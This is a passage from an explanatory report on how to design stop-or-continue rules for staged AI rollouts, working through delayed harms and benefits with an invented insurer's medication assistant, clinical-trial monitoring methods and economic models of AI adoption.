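The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The proposed explanation is that they had come to rely on the AI's highlights and paid less attention without them.

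If the explanation is right, the loss of skill began within three months, but the data can't date it much more precisely. Splitting the 648 later examinations by month would leave about 216 in each, and each month's detection rate would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points, almost as large as the whole decline. The three-month average fits either a fall of 6 points from the first week or no change for six weeks followed by a fall of 12 points. The study also ended too soon to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse once doctors noticed it.

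The explanation is uncertain because the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the earlier unaided rate. Chance could explain that difference, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients, either of which would lower detection rates with and without AI, whether or not doctors had lost any skill.

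A rollout could separate these explanations if some centres received the AI three months later than others. A seasonal change in patients would then appear in both groups at the same time, while a loss of skill would appear first at the centres that received the AI first. The managers would also need to keep some examinations unaided after the AI arrives, to measure what the doctors can do alone.

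Even a clear decline in detection would be only an early marker of the outcome that matters to patients, a cancer that develops because a doctor missed an adenoma. These cancers can take years to develop, so a hospital that waited for them would see no increase in its records for years. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) examined cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk. If that relationship held for changes caused by AI, a fall of 6 points would mean about 20% more of these cancers. But the estimate comes from comparing doctors with one another, and a doctor who finds few adenomas may differ from the others in many ways.

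### Productivity over months and years

The longest delays in benefits appear in studies of whole businesses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. It found that businesses adopting AI for industrial uses lost productivity and profitability at first, while those that had adopted before 2017 later grew faster, a pattern called a J-curve. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of the loss among older establishments came from abandoning structured management practices. Economic models of adoption predict a similar dip when a firm has to invest in reorganising its work before it benefits from the technology.

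The size of the initial loss is very uncertain. AI adoption was associated with a productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points in a simple comparison, and of about 60 points after a statistical correction for businesses choosing whether to adopt. A correction that large depends heavily on its assumptions. The corrected estimate may also apply only to businesses whose decision was affected by the factor the researchers used to make the correction, so 60 points isn't a reliable estimate of the loss a manager should expect from a pilot.

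The length of the dip is even harder to estimate. With surveys four years apart, a business that recovered after one year can look the same as one that recovered after three. The faster growth of early adopters also applies only to businesses that survived. If adopting AI caused some others to close, the later part of the curve is too favourable, as the results of a trial would be if it counted only patients still alive at the end. The technologies studied were also industrial ones adopted before chatbots became common, and newer systems may need less reorganisation.

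Some benefits appear quickly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with access resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The improvement appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then persisted.

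The gradual introduction let the researchers compare agents who already had the assistant with others who didn't yet, and follow each group from its own starting date. This is much better evidence about timing than two surveys four years apart. When a technical fault stopped the assistant from working, agents who had used it for longer continued to work faster, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. The endoscopists' unaided performance, by contrast, seemed to get worse, so a hospital or company can't assume that months of AI use will improve its staff's own skills or that it will weaken them.

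The two productivity studies measure different things, and both results could hold for the same firm. A support team might resolve more chats in the first month while the company as a whole loses money for two years on new software, retraining and changes to other departments. A committee judging the pilot by chats per hour would expand it after a month, while one judging it by annual profit might cancel it after a year. An initial dip makes an early futility analysis riskier than a simple delay does, as in the immunotherapy example.

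## Writing a stop-or-continue rule for an AI rollout

There is no published rule to copy, so an organisation that wants a stop-or-continue rule has to write its own. Suppose a health insurer plans to offer its 300,000 members an AI assistant that answers questions about their medicines. The insurer and its figures are invented, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic short.

### What to settle before the first user starts

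An event is an emergency hospital visit that a reviewer attributes to a medication problem, such as a missed dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The reviewer doesn't know whether the member had the assistant. Without AI, these visits occur at a rate of 2 per 1,000 members per month. Only a member's first visit counts, because repeat visits by the same person are not independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues found in Uber's data that treating observations from the same user as independent produced too many false alarms.

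The insurer draws 40,000 members at random, because volunteers would probably be keener users than the members who get the assistant later. Half get it on the same day and form the first cohort, and the other half wait until the last decision. The first cohort is then fixed, as in Pan and Cai's design.

The control group has to last longer than the effect takes to appear. In an example schedule from Zhao and colleagues, the control group grows to half of all users on day four and disappears on day five, when everyone gets the feature. That works for detecting crashes, but it leaves no control group for measuring a harm that begins in month 3.

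The prior probability that the assistant eventually doubles the hazard is 20%. If it does, the delay (T) is 1, 3 or 6 months, each equally likely.

There is little evidence for such a prior. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about effects that change over time. The experts thought that an effect rarely changes direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But that comparison stops at two months, and it concerns business metrics rather than injuries.

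Longer delays do occur. Facebook weakened the quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after one month but less active after two years. An insurer would still need a further reason to justify choosing 20% over 5% or 40%, such as a plausible way for the assistant to cause harm.

The last step is to write down the decisions and the conditions for each.

| Decision | When | Condition |
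|---|---|---|
| Hold: nobody new gets the assistant | End of any month | 60 or more events in the first cohort that month |
| Withdraw: everyone loses it | After a hold | Probability above 50% that harm has begun |
| Expand: a new cohort gets it | Months 2, 4 and 7 | Probability below 10% of any harm, now or later |

If no condition is met, the insurer holds. Under the earlier formula for harm rules, a 10% limit implies that expanding a harmful assistant is nine times as bad as delaying a harmless one. The 50% limit implies that withdrawing a harmless assistant is as bad as failing to withdraw a harmful one. A more cautious insurer would set the 50% limit lower.

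### What clean months rule out

With 20,000 users and 2 events per 1,000 user-months, the first cohort should have about 40 events a month if the assistant is harmless, and about 80 once a harm that doubles the hazard has begun. A month with 40 events is about 200,000 times less probable under the doubled hazard, so observing one practically rules out that the harm had begun before that month.

If T is one month, the extra events begin in month 2. Two clean months therefore remove that possibility and leave the other two untouched. Before the rollout, the four possibilities had probabilities of 80%, 6.67%, 6.67% and 6.67%. Without the second, the total is 93.33%, and the probability of harm is

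(6.67 + 6.67) / 93.33 = 14.3%

The same step removes the three-month delay after month 4 and the six-month delay after month 7.

| | Start | After 2 clean months | After 4 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 85.7% | 92.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Harm from month 1 | 6.7% | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Harm from month 3 | 6.7% | 7.1% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Harm from month 6 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% | Near 0 |
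| Any harm | 20% | 14.3% | 7.7% | Near 0 |

As with the zero-event bound, ten times as many users would not lower the 14.3%, because none of them would have reached month 4 or month 7.

The rule lets the insurer expand at month 4 but not at month 2. Months 3, 5 and 6 can't lower the probability of harm, because no possible onset gets its first check in those months. The insurer still counts events every month, since the first check might have missed a harm that had already begun.

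The near-certainty after month 7 comes from a prior that allows no delay longer than six months. If the insurer moves two percentage points of that prior from "harmless" to harm delayed by 12 months, the probability of harm after seven clean months is 2/80, or 2.5%, and it stays there until the thirteenth month.

### False alarms and misses at 60 events

Monthly counts vary by chance. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. When 40 events are expected in a month, the chance of 60 or more is 0.19%, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 2.2%. If the hazard doubles, 80 events are expected, and the chance of 59 or fewer, which would cause the rule to miss the increase in its first month, is 0.86%.

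Those rates depend on the background staying at 40. If a bad winter raises it to 50, the false-alarm rate rises to 9% a month. Cases could also cluster, because one wrong answer about a common drug could send several members to hospital in the same week. If clusters double the variance of the counts, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.5% and the miss rate to about 5%.

An alarm is also weaker evidence than its low error rates suggest. A count of exactly 60 is only 4.9 times as probable under a doubled hazard as under an unchanged one. At month 4, after three clean months, the odds that harm has just begun are 6.67 to 86.67 before the new count is included. Multiplying those odds by 4.9 gives a 27% probability that harm has just begun. Each further event doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 60% at 62 events and 96% at 66.

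This is the reason for holding at 60 instead of withdrawing immediately. The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows the background rate exactly, so the withdrawal decision uses the comparison group's count for the same month. With *a* events in the first cohort and *b* in the comparison group, the evidence for a doubled hazard over no change is

likelihood ratio = 2^*a* × (2/3)^(*a* + *b*)

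| First cohort | Comparison group | Likelihood ratio | Probability that harm has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2.8 | 18% |
| 66 | 40 | 16 | 55% |
| 80 | 40 | 890 | 99% |
| 66 | 60 | 0.005 | Below 0.1% |

In the last row, visits rose in both groups, so the assistant is very unlikely to be the cause. Comparing the groups helps avoid blaming the assistant for such a rise, but it can delay detection of a real effect. Even a real doubling fails to reach 50% in its first month about one time in eight, because the comparison group's count varies too.

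### How far ahead the first cohort must be

A clean record can't rule out harm that takes longer to appear than anyone has used the assistant, but the insurer can stagger the rollout so that any late harm appears in the first cohort before the second. The first cohort's head start, g, must be long enough. Let d be the time from the onset of harm to its detection, and w the time needed to confirm the alarm and withdraw the assistant.

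Suppose first that the harm needs continued exposure. Members might slowly stop checking the assistant's answers with a pharmacist, and recover the habit if they lose the assistant in time. The first cohort starts at time 0. Harm begins in it at T, the insurer detects it at T + d and completes the withdrawal at T + d + w. The second cohort starts at g, so harm would begin there at g + T. The withdrawal comes in time if

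T + d + w ≤ g + T, which simplifies to g ≥ d + w

The delay, T, appears on both sides and cancels, because the second cohort has to go through it too. The insurer therefore doesn't need to know how long it is.

Now suppose that a brief exposure is enough. A member might stop taking a blood thinner on the assistant's advice in the first week and have a stroke months later. Withdrawing the assistant afterwards doesn't help, so the second cohort must not start until the harm would have been visible in the first:

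g ≥ T + d

In the example, d and w are each one month. The table applies both conditions, with a two-month head start in the middle columns.

| Delay (T) | Harm detected in first cohort | Assistant withdrawn | Harm would begin in second cohort | Head start needed if brief exposure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 3 | 2 months |
| 3 months | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 5 | 4 months |
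| 6 months | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 8 | 7 months |

With a head start of only one month, a second cohort of 200,000 would spend a month at doubled hazard before the withdrawal and have about 400 extra events. The first cohort isn't protected in either case and has about 80 extra events between onset and withdrawal.

Some harms lie between these extremes. If the damage needs m months of exposure but appears only at T, the second cohort is safe when the withdrawal is complete by g + m. For any m longer than w, the condition is

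g ≥ T + d + w − m

With a six-month delay and damage that takes three months of exposure, the head start has to be five months. The insurer rarely knows how much exposure causes damage, so it is safer to assume that a brief exposure is enough.

Choosing d takes as much care as choosing T. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described ranking changes whose effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the assistant's harm built up at that speed, the expected counts in the first three months after onset would be 51, 66 and 73 instead of 80 each month. The alarm would have an 80% chance of catching the harm by the end of the second month and a 99% chance by the end of the third. If d is three months, g has to be at least four.

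Rare events lengthen d much more. If the background rate were 4 events a month instead of 40, the insurer would need about ten months of data to detect a doubled hazard as reliably, and g would have to be at least 11 months. A larger first cohort can shorten d but not T.

Gene therapy trials use a head start for similar reasons. BGTC, a US partnership that develops gene therapies for rare diseases, says in its playbook that most first-in-human trials treat one person or a small group, then wait a specified interval before treating the next. FDA slides on early trials advise monitoring for at least as long as the effect is expected to last.

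Gene therapy is close to the brief-exposure case, since one dose can make a permanent change. The FDA recommends extended follow-up for delayed harms. If a harm took ten years to appear, satisfying g ≥ T + d would mean treating almost nobody for a decade. A short interval protects the next patients from quick reactions, but protection from slower ones comes from treating few people and following them for a long time.

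BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait a fixed 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones. A flaw that one model passes on to its successor could remain after the older model is switched off, so this case probably resembles brief exposure. If staff need a week to recognise a problem once it starts, the 14-day wait covers delays of up to a week, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would cover delays of 53 to 83 days.

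### How large the next cohort can be

At month 4, the probability of harm is 7.7%, all of it assigned to harm that appears after a six-month delay. The first cohort is four months ahead of the second. The second cohort needs a two-month lead if the harm requires continued exposure, but a seven-month lead if brief exposure is enough. The insurer can still expand, provided it limits how many people it exposes.

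*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a way to decide how many people should receive a release at each stage. Before the release, the company sets a limit on the total damage and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. At each stage, the company uses a Bayesian model and the results so far to find the largest group that keeps the risk within that probability.

Li and colleagues' method would fail to control the risk here if the insurer applied it unchanged. In four sets of simulations with a steady effect, the budget ran out about 1.2% of the time, well within the tolerance of 5%. In a fifth set, the release was harmless at the first stage and became worse at every later one, and the method failed to control the risk. It predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, so after a good start it allows a large group just before the harm begins. Li and colleagues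 suggest reserving part of the budget for later stages if the effect has not yet settled.

The insurer can keep the budget but calculate the risk from its prior on the delay. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of causing more than 1,000 extra events, and a brief exposure would double a member's hazard for a year. That is 24 extra events per 1,000 members. The first cohort could already cause 480, which leaves 520. Because 7.7% is above the tolerance, the second cohort has to be small enough to fit the budget even if the harm is real:

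520 / 0.024 ≈ 21,700 members

The insurer could therefore add another 20,000 members at month 4, but not 200,000. After month 7, the probability of harm is below 5% and the budget no longer limits how many members the insurer can add.

That last step shows a weakness in the tolerance. With the prior that includes a 12-month delay, there is still a 2.5% chance of harm after month 7. A 5% tolerance would therefore allow expansion to everyone, which could cause roughly 7,000 extra events. The tolerance limits the probability of exceeding the budget, but not the size of the excess. If the harm could be very large, the insurer also needs to cap the size of each cohort, regardless of the probability.

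### When the benefit is late

The insurer also runs a pilot in which claims staff use an AI system to draft letters. Managers give the system a 60% chance of raising output, with the gain equally likely to start at month 2, 5 or 8. It takes two months of data to detect a gain. The same method applies, except that flat output now lowers the probability that the system works.

At the start, the probabilities are 40% for no gain and 20% for each starting date. Four flat months remove the earliest date, and the chance that the system works becomes

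(20 + 20) / (40 + 20 + 20) = 50%

| | Start | After 4 flat months | After 7 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system works | 60% | 50% | 33% | Near 0 |
| Probability that a gain shows by the next look | 20% | 25% | 33% | – |

The second row rises while the first falls. If managers thought a 20% chance of seeing a gain justified running the pilot for four months, they have a better reason to run it for three more, provided a month costs the same as before. This comparison leaves out the cost of holding, which could change the answer.

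The deadline also matters. If the budget ends at month 7, the pilot's chance of success, as estimated at month 4, is 25%, even though the system has a 50% chance of working. The 25% is the predictive probability, and the 50% is the posterior probability.

Sigerson and colleagues give two examples in which early results were misleading. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or sensational. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. When Facebook cut its notifications to only the relevant ones, users spent less time there at first but more after a year.

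A futility rule that stopped at any early loss would have ended both experiments. The rule should therefore specify how large a loss the insurer will accept before month 4, especially if staff have to learn new routines.

These examples don't show that waiting usually helps. The workshop's participants thought published accounts exaggerate how often effects reverse, because reversals are more interesting. Companies also tend to end tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the tests that run long are not typical. A manager who wants to continue a pilot that shows no effect can always say the effect will start later. The prior prevents this only if the manager wrote it down before the pilot began.

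### How the rule goes wrong in use

The error rates above assume complete counts and a fixed rule. Small departures from either can make the rule far less sensitive. The table gives the chance of missing a doubled hazard in a single month.

| What happens | Recorded events expected | Alarm at | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 80 | 60 | 0.9% |
| A fifth of users leave and nobody counts their events | 64 | 60 | 29% |
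| A quarter of events go unreported | 60 | 60 | 48% |
| A new definition excludes a quarter of events | 60 | 60 | 48% |
| The committee raises the threshold | 80 | 70 | 12% |

Missing reports distort the comparison most when they are more common in one group. If half of the first cohort's events go unreported but all of the comparison group's are recorded, both groups could show 40 events even though the hazard has doubled in the first. The insurer should use hospital records for both groups instead of complaints sent through the assistant. If some records arrive late, it can lower the expected count to match, as vaccine monitors do. Zhao and colleagues warn that logging faults can increase both false alarms and misses, and they recommend checking data quality during the rollout.

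Users may leave for reasons connected with the harm. Someone who has a bad reaction after following the assistant's advice may delete the assistant the next day. If the insurer counts only active users, it will miss such harms. It should keep every member in the group they were assigned to and follow them after they stop, as the later rofecoxib analysis tried to do. This makes the measured effect smaller if many people stop early, but it preserves the randomized comparison.

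The comparison can also become biased if people avoid working without AI. In an experiment on how AI affects software developers' speed, METR (2026) randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that the results probably understated the benefit of AI and were an unreliable guide to its size.

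The insurer's waiting members could ask a public chatbot about their medicines. If 30% do, and the chatbot also doubles their hazard, the comparison group has 52 events a month instead of 40, and the ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 1.54. The insurer can't forbid this, but it can ask a sample of members what they use and adjust the comparison accordingly.

A change to the definition of an event often seems like an improvement. In month 4, for example, the reviewers might decide to exclude visits shorter than four hours because most are minor. If this removes a quarter of the events, the count falls for a reason unrelated to safety and can no longer be compared with the old threshold of 60. The insurer can avoid the problem by applying the new definition to both groups and to every earlier month, then recalculating the threshold before anyone sees the next count.

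Moving the threshold is harder to prevent, because there is usually an argument for it. Suppose 63 events occur in month 4 and a manager points out that flu has been bad this year. Raising the threshold to 70 would let the expansion proceed, but the chance of missing a real doubling would rise from 0.9% to 12%. The rule already includes a comparison group that can be used to check the flu explanation. If the waiting members had 58 events, the manager is probably right and the hold can end without changing the threshold. If they had 40, flu is a poor explanation. Any change to the threshold should apply only to future months, and the people who approve it should not have seen the results by group.

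## What waiting costs and what it teaches

The insurer's 10% limit on expanding came from a rough judgement that expanding a harmful assistant is nine times as bad as delaying a harmless one. If the insurer assigns a value to each outcome, it can calculate when waiting is worthwhile. Economists have modelled the same choice for AI as a whole. Their advice ranges from adopting it over several decades to adopting it at once, mainly because they assume different things about how people learn of a harm and whether they can undo adoption.

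### Expand now or hold for two months

After two clean months, the insurer could offer the assistant to 200,000 more members. Each member values it at $2 a month, so delaying the offer by two months costs $0.8 million. The insurer prices an extra emergency visit, including the suffering, at $5,000. If the assistant is harmful, brief exposure doubles a member's hazard for a year, as in the earlier budget calculation. That would mean 4,800 extra visits, at a cost of $24 million.

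| Loss | If harm appears in the first cohort within two months | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Expand now | $24 million | 0 |
| Hold for two months | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

The table leaves out harm that takes longer than two months to appear, because the hold would not prevent it. It also omits the small benefit that members would get from a harmful assistant before it was withdrawn.

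If p is the probability that harm will appear during the hold, expanding now loses $24 million × p on average, and holding loses $0.8 million. The choice flips at

p = 0.8 / 24 = 3.3%

At this point, the probability of a harm with a three-month delay is 7.1%. Expanding now would lose $1.7 million on average, so the insurer should hold. If members valued the assistant at $5 a month, holding would cost $2 million, and the insurer should expand because the probability would be below the new threshold of 8.3%.

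After four clean months, the probability of harm is 7.7%, and any harm would have a six-month delay. Holding for two more months would cost $0.8 million and reveal nothing, because the extra visits would not begin until month 7. Holding for three more months would cost $1.2 million and prevent an expected loss of $1.8 million. The insurer should therefore hold for three months or not at all.

The probability needed to justify a hold is the monthly cost of waiting times the number of months until the harm would show, divided by the cost of the harm. For the three-month hold, it is 5%. To check for a 12-month delay, the insurer would have to hold for six more months after month 7, which would require a probability of 10%. In the earlier example, this delay had a probability of only 2.5%.

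Statisticians call the gain from deciding later, with more data, the expected value of sample information. In the first calculation, it is $1.7 million. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (2021) applies the same idea to extending the follow-up of a survival study. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that a low predictive probability is a rough sign that this value is small, since the remaining data are unlikely to change the decision. A designer who prices the errors can still control false positives by adjusting the prices until the rule has the desired error rate, as *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* points out.

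The $24 million figure depends on the assumption that brief exposure is enough to cause lasting harm. If the harm stops when members lose access to the assistant, the first cohort's two-month head start already protects the others, and holding has almost no value.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after learning that it harms students.

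Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that there will be one. If μ is that probability and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, then

rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology, so it assumes that society learns as much from a year of waiting as from a year of use. Under this assumption, early adoption adds risk without adding information, so gradual adoption is best.

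In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Applying their formula gives this path, as long as no disaster occurs:

| Year | Probability of a disaster | Share of sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
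|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

In the long run, a technology that is more capable and grows faster should be adopted more slowly. Greater capability makes a disaster worse, and faster growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little. This holds only when damages are large. When a sector's damage is smaller than the output it gets from the technology, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

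The start is slow partly because the example assumes the two technologies begin with equal quality, so a sector gains almost nothing by switching in the first few years. An AI system that already saves a company money would justify an earlier start.

If a disaster took longer to arrive, 40 years on average, adoption at the lower growth rate would begin earlier, in about year 15 instead of year 18, because the danger is less immediate. It would finish later, in year 51 instead of year 43, because each year without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety.

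But this calculation still assumes that society would learn of the danger just by waiting. If a harm appears only after a person has used the technology for a year, ten years without users provide no evidence about it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help society learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

### Gans: only use reveals the danger

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the share that adopted it, so a planner who allows no adoption learns nothing.

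Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the planner could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 1/4.

Now let the probability of harm be 30%. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But there is a 70% chance that AI turns out to be harmless and brings a benefit in the second period, worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 today. If AI turns out to be harmful, the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The total is 0.43, so the planner should still adopt AI everywhere to learn whether it is harmful, despite expecting a loss in the first period.

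If adoption is irreversible, the planner learns of the harm but has to live with it. The table shows the best first-period choice for the same invented figures.

| Probability of harm | No learning possible | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts |
| 20% | Everyone adopts | Everyone adopts | 69% adopt |
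| 27% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | 45% adopt |
| 35% | Nobody adopts | Everyone adopts | Nobody adopts |
| 45% | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts | Nobody adopts |

With these figures, adoption stops being worthwhile at 39% if it is reversible and at about 29% if it is not. The formulas in Gans's 2024 manuscript would give higher limits, 61% and 33%. The first formula has a sign error, and the second omits the condition that partial adoption must be better than none.

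Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a lab can find the harm, an assumption Gans calls "lab learning". Their case for caution also depends on adoption being hard to undo. Gans shows that if adoption is instead reversible, the prospect of learning in the lab gives no reason to hurry or to wait.

Either assumption can be right, depending on the harm. Researchers can find ways around a model's safeguards before it is released, but they can't observe a slow loss of skill among the doctors who use it until after release. Gans similarly argues that tests outside the market work well when the same process operates there as in the market, and less well when the outcome depends on how people change their behaviour.

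The case for speed depends on Gans's planner learning about the harm by the end of the first period, so a long delay undermines it. If the harm takes longer than that to appear, the planner cannot detect it by then, whatever the share of adopters. The limit then falls back to 25%, the same as with no learning. At a 30% probability of harm, full adoption would expose everyone without the planner learning anything.

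His model also undervalues small groups when the harm is common. The insurer's first cohort contains only 7% of its members, but the cohort's monthly count would have a 99% chance of detecting a doubled hazard in the first month after onset.

### What a larger first group can speed up

Adding users helps most when the event is rare. Suppose the relevant emergency visits are a tenth as common as in the earlier example, at 0.2 per 1,000 members a month, and the assistant doubles that rate after six months. As before, withdrawing the assistant takes a month.

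| | 20,000 first users | 200,000 first users |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the harm begins | 6 months | 6 months |
| Further time to detect it | 10 months | 1 month |
| Total time to an answer | 16 months | 7 months |
| Extra visits, if harm stops with exposure | 44 | 80 |
| Extra visits, if brief exposure raises risk for a year | 48 | 480 |

If the harm stops with exposure, the larger group provides an answer nine months sooner but leads to 36 more visits. Detecting the harm takes about 40 extra visits in either group, and the difference arises during the month needed for withdrawal. The earlier answer can be worth those visits if the assistant is probably useful, which supports Gans's argument. If brief exposure causes lasting harm, getting the answer nine months sooner leads to 432 more visits.

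Adding users cannot produce an answer before month 6. For the more common visits in the original example, detection takes only a month, so a cohort ten times larger would save less than a month. Starting the small cohort two months earlier would save two months in either case, which is a reason to begin early with few people. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

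The same limit applies in clinical trials. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) derives a stopping rule that weighs the cost of each extra pair of patients against the value of a better treatment decision for future patients. In the model, faster recruitment puts more patients into the trial before the first result arrives, but doesn't make that result arrive sooner.

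Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, applied the rule to past data from ProFHER, a British trial that compared surgery with a sling for broken shoulders. The trial recruited about 47 pairs of patients a year and the analysis used outcomes after one year, so about 47 of the 125 pairs had enrolled before the first outcome was available. If recruitment had been twice as fast, about 94 pairs would have enrolled by then.

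An extra pair cost about £4,080. The rule would have ended recruitment at 107 pairs, saved about 5% of the research budget and led to the same recommendation as the full trial, the sling. But being able to stop early can add little. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* compares the rule with a trial whose size is fixed in advance by the same weighing of costs and benefits. In ProFHER and one of the two other trials examined, early stopping added less than 1% to the expected net benefit.

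### A limited test, then release or withdrawal

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a planner who can either release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the planner releases the system or withdraws it. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Mythos model announced in April 2026, as a real example of such a test.

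The chance that the test yields information rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less. For one parameter value the formula allows, testing on a quarter of the users needed for certainty gives a 50% chance. The best policy is to release immediately if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, and otherwise run a test. The test should be larger when the information is more valuable and smaller when exposing each user is more harmful.

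The result about regulation also assumes that developers bear only part of the harm they cause and are more optimistic than society about its size. Making them pay for the damage afterwards is then not enough, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism, but the regulator can't observe what developers believe, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. The regulator can avoid both problems by limiting the number of test users and then using the results to decide on release.

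Even if the insurer can't undo the exposure of its first 20,000 users, their experience can still protect the other 280,000 members. Guerreiro and colleagues' treatment of irreversible release is too simple for a staged rollout like this because they give the second period no weight. Under that assumption a test has no value, and the regulator permits systems with a positive expected benefit and forbids the rest.

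A more serious problem arises when the delay is so long that the harm begins after the test ends, because the test can then only understate the harm. The model assumes that the harm during the test equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so the test is as likely to exaggerate the harm as to understate it. With a late harm, the regulator would see a good result and approve a harmful system. The planner chooses how many people to test, but when harm can appear late, the planner must also decide how long to follow them.

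### Pilot early, commit late

A company that buys an AI system early also risks missing a better one released soon after. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models three options: deploy fully now, run a pilot and decide later, or wait and decide later. Full deployment brings benefits immediately, but the money spent can't be recovered, and the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and brings no immediate benefit, but it builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

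The table shows the value of each option in one of Tewari's examples, in which the available technology is expected to improve by 80%. The units are arbitrary.

| Share of later improvement that an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

The pilot is best if the installed system would soon be out of date, and immediate deployment is best if the company can upgrade the system easily. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to start a pilot now and postpone full deployment. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of real returns. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

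The pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than its cost, which is 0.12 here. Tewari assumes that the company has gained these skills by the time it decides. If staff needed eight months to learn and the pilot ended after four, its value could fall to 0.014 − 0.12 = −0.106, and waiting would be better.

The model does not cover the other purpose of a pilot, finding out whether the system works or causes harm. Tewari treats the amount of learning as known in advance and lists this as a limitation. A company that used the model to justify a pilot would still need a rule for ending it, and Tewari recommends specifying in advance which results would lead to deployment and which to abandonment.

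What a company learns can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development and includes the loss of safety knowledge as capability advances. In one version, half of that knowledge survives each fixed step in capability. If a developer took such a step every three months, only a quarter of what it knew at the start would still apply after six months. Pausing first to learn is therefore not always best, although postponing the pause leaves people unprotected until then. Tewari advises using a pilot to learn things that will remain useful when the model changes, such as how to measure the quality of its output and which cases need human judgement.

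## Where the assumptions of trial monitoring fail for AI

The insurer's calculations assumed that the assistant is the same product in month 7 as in month 1, that members don't affect one another, that early users resemble later ones, that harmful events are common enough to count, that withdrawing the assistant ends the exposure, and that whoever runs the stopping rule will follow it. Clinical trials usually come close to meeting these conditions, but AI rollouts often don't, and some of these failures are easier to correct than others.

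### The treatment stays the same

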